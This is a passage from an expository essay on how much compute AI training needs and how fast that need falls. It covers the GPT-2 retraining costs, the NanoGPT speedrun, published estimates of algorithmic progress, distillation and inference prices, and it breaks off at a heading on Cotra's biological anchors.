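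Step-by-step reasoning gets around the limit more generally. A model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there, so each new token allows another pass through all the layers. With 100 layers, 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to 100,000 layer steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens of reasoning it may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the reasoning adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer with a slightly modified architecture can keep track of the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

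Transformers avoid serial work in training, but not when they generate text, which they do one token at a time. A long answer therefore takes time to write however many chips are available. One conversation also gives each chip little to do in parallel, so companies process many conversations together to keep their chips busy. Training a model to reason has the same difficulty, because the model has to write out its attempts before the computer can score them.

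A few researchers have built small networks that repeat steps internally without generating intermediate text. Guan Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters, on about 1,000 examples per task. It solved 40 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, measured 32 percent on puzzles it keeps private. It also found that the model did nearly as well when an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced its two-level design, and that repeatedly refining the answer mattered more.

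Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and only two layers, but it applies them hundreds of times to improve a draft answer. It solved 45 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 87 percent of a set of very hard sudokus. Training it for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100s. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak, that is at most about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the Grok 4 figure.

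These models show that serial computation can make up for a much smaller size on some problems. But each is trained for one kind of puzzle, partly on many altered copies of the examples, and can't hold a conversation or write a program. Large language models have since scored far higher than both on the ARC puzzles.

Repeating layers can also help general language models, but training them still takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and pass each token through the same layers several times. On many tests, they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. Training took 7.7 trillion tokens, and every extra pass added computation, so most of the saving was in memory.

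## Retraining GPT-2 for 600 times less money

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough for individuals to train an equivalent model with newer methods and compare the costs. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices. At $8 an hour for each device, the run cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots, matched GPT-2 after 3.04 hours of training on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calls this a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

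The comparison uses CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, according to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 and nanochat's model scored 0.2585. Both models are weak by current standards, and the documentation compares nanochat's ability to a kindergartener's.

### Dividing up the 600

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that fits the chips better, and 8 from better training text. He says he didn't check this in detail. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30 percent more computation each year, which compounds to about 6 over seven years. The other three are guesses. Since the four have to multiply to 600, an error in one means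 an error in another.

Prices and specifications give almost the same hardware factor. Gundlach lists a TPU v3 device at 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and the ones nanochat used cost about $3 an hour each, so a dollar bought 6.3 times as much peak computation as on the TPU. Gundlach gets a factor of about 11 for the years up to 2024, but he uses the H100's peak for networks with some weights set to zero. With the ordinary peak, his prices give 5.5.

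The remaining factor of about 94 comes from doing fewer operations and keeping the chips busier. The split depends on how many times OpenAI passed GPT-2's training text through the network, which it didn't report. Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens implies about ten passes and, by the 6ND rule, 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is only 11 percent of what the devices could have done in a week. Epoch AI assumes 20 passes, or 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 24 percent. For nanochat, suppose the chips ran at half their peak, which is plausible for a single machine that exchanges no data with others. The run then took about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the savings divide as follows:

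| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | With 10 passes | With 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More peak computation per dollar | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Fewer operations | 40 (5 × 8) | 21 | 44 |
| Busier chips | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

Byrnes's guesses are therefore plausible, but this calculation doesn't show whether the drop in operations came from algorithms or from text. An earlier retraining helps separate the two. In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The run took 24 hours and cost $672 on the same kind of machine as nanochat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Less than two years later, nanochat was nearly eight times faster without newer chips.

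Better text probably contributed little either, since both runs used FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. The 2024 run needed just under 30 billion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On the assumption above, nanochat used about a sixth of that. Between 2019 and 2024, when the text did change, the number of operations fell by a factor of 3 to 7. This suggests that Byrnes's factor of 5 for algorithms is about right or slightly low, and his factor of 8 for data is slightly high.

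The comparison is rough because HellaSwag and CORE are different targets. The 2024 run also avoided GPT-2's repeated passes over the same text, which saves compute regardless of the text's quality. Gundlach suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounts for only a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest came from knowing how much text to use and not repeating it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

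The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, as fast as possible. Under the rules from early 2025, copied on Ecosyste.ms, every run uses eight H100s and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Contestants may change the network, the update rule and the code, but not the stream of training text, so differences in data can't explain differences in speed. They must also repeat the run often enough to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

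Karpathy's version from May 2024, the starting point, took 45 minutes. The record fell below 3 minutes in January 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts its fall to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments, three Yale students cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). According to conference slides from AI Engineer (2026), contestants later reached 79.7 seconds, and a company called Recursive reported 77.5 seconds from an automated research system. The 77.5-second run is 35 times faster than Karpathy's version.

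These were the five largest steps, all in the first six months:

| Change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Several design changes, including a new formula for the units' outputs | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| FlexAttention, a library for efficiently limiting which tokens attention compares | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |
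| Extra connections that skip layers, with some smaller changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
| The Muon update rule | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |

Together they made training five times faster, and dozens of smaller changes contributed another factor of seven.

Muon, which Khona and colleagues later tested in much larger models, is the contest's best-known invention. An update to a grid of weights can be broken down into independent directions of different strengths, and a few strong ones usually dominate. Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the weaker directions also count. The standard calculation for this would have been too slow to be useful. Muon saves time only because its designers found a way to approximate it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which parallel chips such as GPUs do very quickly. Muon needs about a third less training text and adds less than 2 percent to the running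 time.

Most of the speed-up came from ideas that already existed elsewhere. In its April note, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which had made training 31 times faster. It credits a factor of 6.7 to techniques contestants imported unchanged, 3.0 to ones they adapted, and 1.6 to ones they invented. The early records therefore mostly show how far Karpathy's simple starting version lagged behind the best practice of 2024.

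The later records are better evidence of how much remained to be discovered. From record 19, in January 2025, to record 82, in April 2026, training time fell by 57 percent, and no single change contributed more than 8 percent. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 percent reduction took about 16 hours of work, with no clear rise over the period. At that rate, another halving would take about 1,100 hours, though METR doubts that the rate would hold over a wider range. The 16-hour figure is also uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contestants and a language model's estimates of how long each change took.

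The 82 records took about 1,650 hours in total by this estimate, less than one person's working year. The estimate excludes the research behind the imported ideas. Contestants also spent little on experiments, and one of the two METR interviewed said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

Gundlach found that the largest share of the speed-up came from changes to the network's design. He also estimated the FLOP used in each record and concluded that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Changes that only made the hardware run faster sped up training by a factor of about 1.1. The token counts are consistent with this, since by the time the record reached 3 minutes, training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of tokens nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

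He calculates an improvement of 1.61-fold a year by spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, assuming that Karpathy's starting version was about as efficient as the methods of 2019. The rate was several times higher over the two years of the contest itself.

### Why the speedrun's gain is so large

A factor of about 30 from algorithms alone is far more than Byrnes's 5, partly because the contest fixes the size of the model. Karpathy's version trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, and by that point a small improvement in loss takes a lot of extra text. A recipe that lowers the loss slightly can therefore save a large share of the run. Contestants also tune their settings to one exact target, and some of those settings wouldn't help another model.

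A test on a larger model suggests the gains partly carry over to larger models. In October 2024, the small model's record was between 12 and 13 minutes, about 3.5 times faster than at the start. The same recipe in a model of 1.5 billion parameters matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for 2.5 times less money than Karpathy's version. Karpathy says many of nanochat's improvements also came from the speedrun. But nanochat trained only eight times faster than his 2024 run, while the small model's record time had already fallen 19-fold by late 2025.

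### The ceiling on faster code

Code optimizations can only bring a program up to the chip's peak speed. A program running at 40 percent of the peak can become at most 2.5 times faster on that chip. Lower-precision arithmetic raises the peak, but this also has a limit, since a number takes up at least one bit, and the gain can be small in practice. Mintlify lists a nanochat run with 8-bit arithmetic at 2.91 hours, only 4 percent faster than the 3.04-hour run, though it trained a slightly different model.

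Large training runs have come little closer to their hardware's peak speed over the years. According to figures collected by one of Byrnes's readers, developers reached 30 percent of peak speed on a single GPU in 2019, 46 percent on about 6,000 chips in 2022, 55 percent on 12,000 in 2024, and 39 percent on 32,000 in 2025. Engineers did a great deal of work in those years, but much of it went into handling the extra traffic in larger clusters.

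Byrnes warns that this work is easy to count twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of peak, then buys more chips, and the added traffic lowers utilization to 40 percent. Its engineers then rewrite the code to restore it to 60 percent. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the growth in its hardware, it overstates its progress, because the larger cluster is no more efficient than the old one.

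How much optimization can help also depends on how carelessly the first version was written. Byrnes guesses that it could make a hastily written program 20 times faster, though some readers thought even 10 was too high. The speedrun started from code that Karpathy had already optimized, which helps explain why faster execution contributed so little to its gains.

It is unclear how much GPT-2's original code wasted. METR's April note cites two estimates of the total gain since 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold gain in training time on fixed hardware, and Gundlach estimates a gain of about 75-fold in cost. Dividing by the speedrun's factor of 31 leaves a 23-fold gain before the contest began on Whitfill's estimate, but only 2.4-fold on Gundlach's. The estimates measure slightly different things, but they probably differ so much largely because OpenAI published little about the original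 run.

### Better text or better recipes

Patel and Han tested data and algorithms separately, in an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because a model's loss isn't comparable across collections of text.

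At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest recipe gave 3.7. Repeated passes over the same text can't explain much of the gain from the newest text, because a well-balanced run of that size needs roughly 6 or 7 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. That gain must come mostly from the quality of the text, at least for these tests. It is well above Gundlach's range of 2 to 4.

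Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, but the combined gain they measured is only about a third of what independent gains would produce. Independent gains would multiply, cutting the required compute by a factor of 3.7 × 12.0, or about 44. They compared the full 2019 combination with the full 2025 one and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. If both separate gains were measured from the 2019 combination, a developer who already has the 2025 text gains only another factor of 1.25 from the 2025 recipe, rather than 3.7.

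Their argument for independence uses a grid of all 49 combinations, each trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each collection explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a sum of fixed effects can fit well even when the improvements overlap heavily. For four combinations with such overlap, whose gains are 1, 3.7, 12 and 15, it explains 94 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the gains. The grid also has only one run per combination, so some of the remaining 12 percent is noise.

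The measured combined gain is 15-fold, and some of the shortfall from 44-fold may be due to the small scale rather than a real overlap. For a 44-fold saving, a run of about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would have to match one of 10¹⁹, and models that small may do little better than guessing.

The largest of these runs used about a fifty-millionth of the compute of Grok 4. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in large models, which have room for both mediocre and good text. They also tuned each recipe only lightly. Different tests could have changed the result, since English multiple-choice questions measure little of what a model learns from a collection's computer code and patents.

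They think work on recipes mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, updates can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend too long waiting for data. A large run may be impossible without changes that prevent these failures, even if those changes save nothing in a small run. Gundlach makes a similar point about faster code. The switch from LSTMs to transformers also brought larger gains at larger scale, which is another reason to expect small experiments to understate the value of recipes.

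### What OpenAI could have done with 2019 hardware

Even without the 6.3-fold saving from cheaper hardware, the methods, code and text of 2026 would have cut the cost of training GPT-2 from $43,000 to about $460. OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 devices for a week. With those improvements, one device running at half its peak speed could have trained an equivalent model in two and a half days. OpenAI therefore needed most of its parallel hardware because of poor text, idle chips and an inefficient training recipe.

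The learning algorithms were less immature than this suggests. Byrnes's factor of 5 over seven years and Patel and Han's 3.7 over six both come to a factor of about 1.25 a year, though the jump from Karpathy's 2024 run to nanochat was faster. Gains from better text don't count against Christiano's claim that students from 1990 could soon have come near the state of the art, because his claim assumes they have modern data. The speedrun mostly supports him too, since its contestants got most of their gains quickly by applying known techniques. The many small improvements since January 2025 fit the opposing view better, because they made an already heavily studied recipe more than twice as fast.

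Even so, the speedrun could only find methods that suit GPUs. Every contestant has to use eight H100s, and the fastest run wins, so a method that needed a tenth of the operations but had to do them one after another would lose.

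## Frontier language models: how fast the compute for a given capability falls

Frontier models are too large to retrain again and again, as volunteers do with GPT-2, so researchers estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls by comparing models that developers have already released. They need each model's release date, training compute and score on some measure of ability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so there is little usable data.

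Researchers use these data in two ways to estimate how fast the required compute falls. They can pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them over time. The slope of the line is the rate. Or they can write a formula that relates ability to compute and date, fit it to all the models, and calculate the rate from the fitted values. The first method needs few assumptions but often depends on a handful of models, while the second uses more of the data but gives a wrong answer if the assumed relationship is wrong.

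### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

The most widely cited estimate comes from a formula. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on standard collections of Wikipedia and news text. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law, in which the loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D grow. Then they replaced N and D with effective quantities that also grow with the calendar year Y:

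N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a base year, and a and b measure how fast better methods make up for fewer parameters and less text. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The fitted values imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still bases its range of two- to sixfold a year on this study.

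The total of 22,000-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain, is an extrapolation of the rate of progress over 2014 to 2023. It is very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold over nine years. The 22,000-fold figure uses a slightly faster rate, taken from the ten versions of the formula that predicted best. Ho and his co-authors warn that they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models in their data.

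Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more than better algorithms did. The team attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement between particular pairs of models to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

Later models generally used more compute, which makes the effects of compute and date hard to separate. The formula also assumes that an improvement cuts compute by the same factor at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two changes that save more in larger runs. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, therefore calls the 8-month figure mostly an artefact of the method. A reader replied that the post-2018 data include models of many sizes from different years, which should in principle separate the two effects, although the result would be very noisy.

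### When good laboratories choose their own budgets

An estimate of this kind is a residual, meaning that it attributes to software any improvement that growth in compute and data doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity growth the same way. The estimate of software's contribution will be too low if the formula overstates the effect of compute.

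Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the formula probably does misattribute gains, because laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' benefit to data, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. It then understates progress in methods. But a laboratory with better methods might lead the field with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. In that case the formula underestimates the benefit of data and overstates progress in methods.

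Whitfill doesn't know which effect is stronger. In simulations where the true growth rate was 45 percent a year, a moderate correlation between good methods and large datasets lowered the estimate to 16.5 percent, and the opposite correlation raised it to 93 percent.

He offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. In the 2024 fit, loss falls with roughly the 0.04 power of the amount of data. In experiments that hold the method fixed, he puts the power at about 0.37. To get the rate of progress, the team divides the yearly improvement by this power, so the larger value would make progress about nine times slower. Applied to the whole estimate, that would stretch the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and cut the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 1.1-fold. (With the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the factor would be seven.)

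Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. The two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho's team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Still, Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating.

### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

Recent studies measure ability by scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rather than by loss on a fixed text. This choice affects the answer because better training text can raise benchmark scores a lot but, as Byrnes notes, does little for a model's loss on old Wikipedia articles. Benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason.

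Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × log(F) + b

where k is how much ability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size, so this step avoids most of Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to produce the same improvement, log(F) would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means multiplying F by e^1.77. The required compute therefore fell about sixfold a year.

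The weak point is k, which comes from 12 models made by one company. The first two Llama families imply rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Extra compute seemed to improve performance less in that family, so the formula assigns more of the overall improvement to software. Across the families, the plausible range is from no progress to 50-fold a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used lines instead of a formula. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a published index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. These are six of his 12 lines:

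| Score on the index | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7-fold |

The median of all 12 lines is a 16-fold fall in compute per year for a given capability. An average that gives more weight to the lines Scher trusts is close to 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, he guesses 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

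Short lines produce implausibly high rates. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got; training methods had not improved tenfold in a week. The method also selects for mistakes, since underestimating a model's compute makes that model likely to set a record. Scher's early versions gave a rate of 200-fold a year until he corrected several such entries.

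Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, told Scher that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. He suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had caused the high rates. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. Both then forecast how little compute a model would need by September 2026 to match one that DeepSeek had released a year earlier. Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's a 13-fold fall, a much smaller disagreement than the one they had about the method.

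In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that published estimates of how fast the compute for a given capability falls run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. His own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he says it might change from day to day. He is somewhat reassured that different approaches all allow for rapid progress. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the studies rely on the same uncertain estimates of training compute.

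If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would fall nearly a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain such a large drop, since the two networks don't look that different. He therefore gives much of the credit to better data and larger training runs, and Patel and Han's small experiments support him on data.

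### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Two OpenAI models show how much depends on the method. GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released in August 2025, both took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, GPT-3 got about 44 percent right and gpt-oss-20b about 85 percent.

To turn the difference in scores into a saving in compute, we need to know how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach 85 percent. OpenAI never tried this, but GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, after a training run that outsiders usually put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 65 times GPT-3's. If GPT-4's methods were at least as good as GPT-3's, the older methods would have needed at least that much. A 65-fold saving over 5.2 years is about 2.2-fold a year.

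Ho used the trend among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls two- to fivefold a year. Over 5.2 years, that compounds to a reduction of between 37-fold and 4,300-fold. The total reduction is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 100, even when the compute and scores are roughly known.

The comparison also favours the newer model in two ways. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it uses far more computation per question than GPT-3 did. OpenAI may also have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models, as one of Scher's readers suggested, in which case the figure of 3 × 10²³ FLOP leaves out much of the compute used to produce the model.

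### Why followers need less than leaders

Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier is instead how much further the best models get with a given amount of compute because of better software. To measure that, we would need to know how an old method would have performed in a run that nobody carried out.

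In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their formula gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, which addresses part of Whitfill's objection. Methods shared by the whole field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or around 3.5-fold a year. The least compute used to reach a modest score fell much more, 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. A model had already reached that score by January 2023, 26 months before the data end, so these falls average about sixfold and 60-fold a year, respectively.

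One estimate attributes 80 to 90 percent of the improvement in frontier models' performance to compute. That share may be too high, because it depends on training compute having grown nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × training tokens). GPT-4.5 would therefore have needed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used less compute than that, software would account for more of the improvement.

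*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt very fast rates. It uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate how well the better models score on six benchmarks for a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, curves fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. If software had cut the required compute 20-fold a year on those tasks, later models should have scored clearly above the old curves. Scores kept advancing only in mathematics. Developers have worked hard to train models in mathematical reasoning, so rapid progress may be concentrated in the skills they target.

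Followers have the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, and often roughly how the leader got it. They can also train for the tests. A company building a small model in 2025 knew which benchmarks customers would look at, and questions from older benchmarks had spread across the web and into training text. Shah thinks this inflates catch-up rates. Ho expects only a modest effect, because models also improve on tasks nobody trained them for.

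Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably matters more. In ordinary training, a network is shown only the word that came next in the text. A stronger model can supply probabilities for every word that might have come next, so the smaller network learns more from each example. DistilBERT, a 2019 version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of the original's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took about 3 percent of the original's compute.

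A large model can also write new training text, such as exercises with worked solutions. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on a lot of this synthetic data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, the largest advantage they found. They don't say why, but synthetic data is a likely reason.

### Whether the large model was necessary

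Researchers who compare a distilled model with its predecessors usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Suppose the large model takes T operations to train and each small one takes 0.03T, as with DistilBERT. The first small model then requires 1.03T in total, slightly more than training the large model alone. A hundred would require 4T, or 0.04T each. Distillation therefore saves compute only when developers make more than one small model from the same large one.

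A small model that learned from a large one shows that a small network can hold the ability, and that running it takes less hardware. But the large network may still have been needed to find the solution that the small one copied. Similarly, a 1994 PC could have run the chess program Stockfish but couldn't have done the testing used to develop it.

Distillation also can't advance the frontier by itself. Ho notes that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation gives models of about that ability with less compute, but doesn't let anyone surpass that ability with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

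Scher counts distilled models anyway, because he wants to know how soon other groups will be able to reproduce a dangerous ability, and those groups can use whatever models exist at the time. For that purpose, the compute already used to train those models does not count. He admits that this depends on access, since a company can refuse to let rivals use its models. Companies with little compute have a strong reason to learn from those with more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

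Training a small model without any help from larger ones would better test whether intelligence needs vast hardware. The Rosetta Stone estimate comes closest to this test, because Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled and still found that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year. But developers often don't reveal how they made their training data, so some distilled models probably remained. Even nanochat, which matched GPT-2 cheaply, had some help from a larger model, since the makers of its training text used a 70-billion-parameter model to grade sample web pages for educational value.

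The pairs that Scher uses as a check have the same difficulty. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall in compute per year. The Qwen team reports training the small model on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. Scher also compared the versions of the two models from before post-training and found their abilities very close.

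### Amodei's fourfold a year

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has seen far more unpublished results than any of these researchers. He wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that give the same result for less money. Most are around 1.2-fold, some are about twofold, and a few are about tenfold. He recalled his team's 2020 estimate of a 1.68-fold gain per year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold per year.

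Byrnes doesn't believe Amodei's figure of a fourfold algorithmic gain each year. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked on transformers, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes thinks even a lenient reading of Amodei's account implies at least 3,000-fold. He can't find gains of that size among the known improvements. He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice, for example when engineers work to keep chips busy as clusters grow. Another example would be a new chip that is faster with less precise numbers. If engineers adapt the training method to those numbers and the price of training falls by a factor of 1.3, Amodei might count that as an algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see the same gain in the chip's specifications.

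Several readers defended Amodei. One pointed out that he was describing the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes softened his own wording but doubted that progress could be much faster now than in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find. The reader answered that many more people now work on the problem, and Scher also thought progress had sped up. Another reader had assumed that compute multipliers included better data, which would make the fourfold figure much easier to explain. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests that they don't.

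A simpler explanation is that Amodei's fourfold fall may be in dollars rather than FLOP. In the passage, he says that new hardware has the same effect as a better method, and that the 1.68 figure left hardware out. A dollar buys 30 percent more computation each year, so dividing 4 by 1.3 leaves about threefold for software. On that reading his guess is close to the older estimate, but a forecaster who multiplied the fourfold figure by the growth in computation per dollar would be counting the hardware twice, as Byrnes fears.

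### The price of running a model

The price of using a model has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one, but the fall in price reflects cheaper chips and competition as well as better software. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Developers can also lower the price by using more compute in training. They can train a small model for much longer than would be efficient for training alone, which makes it as good as a larger one and cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed for each use about tenfold.

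The price per token can mislead because models that reason at length use many more tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B cost more than the larger model it outperformed because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer. Gundlach and other colleagues accounted for this in a separate 2025 study and found that the price of a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about threefold a year when they included only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

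That is almost the same as the 2024 estimate for training, but Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. He attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation. One reader objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep prices falling, because as the large models get better, developers can distil them into ever smaller ones that reach the same score.

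## Forecasts of advanced AI that depend on future efficiency

Some forecasts of when AI will gain a new capability assume that the compute needed for it will keep falling. The forecaster estimates how much compute the capability would take with today's methods, then guesses how fast that amount will fall and how fast the largest training runs will grow. The forecast is the year in which the largest run first uses as much compute as the capability needs. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned Carlsmith's brain estimate.

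### Cotra's biological anchors

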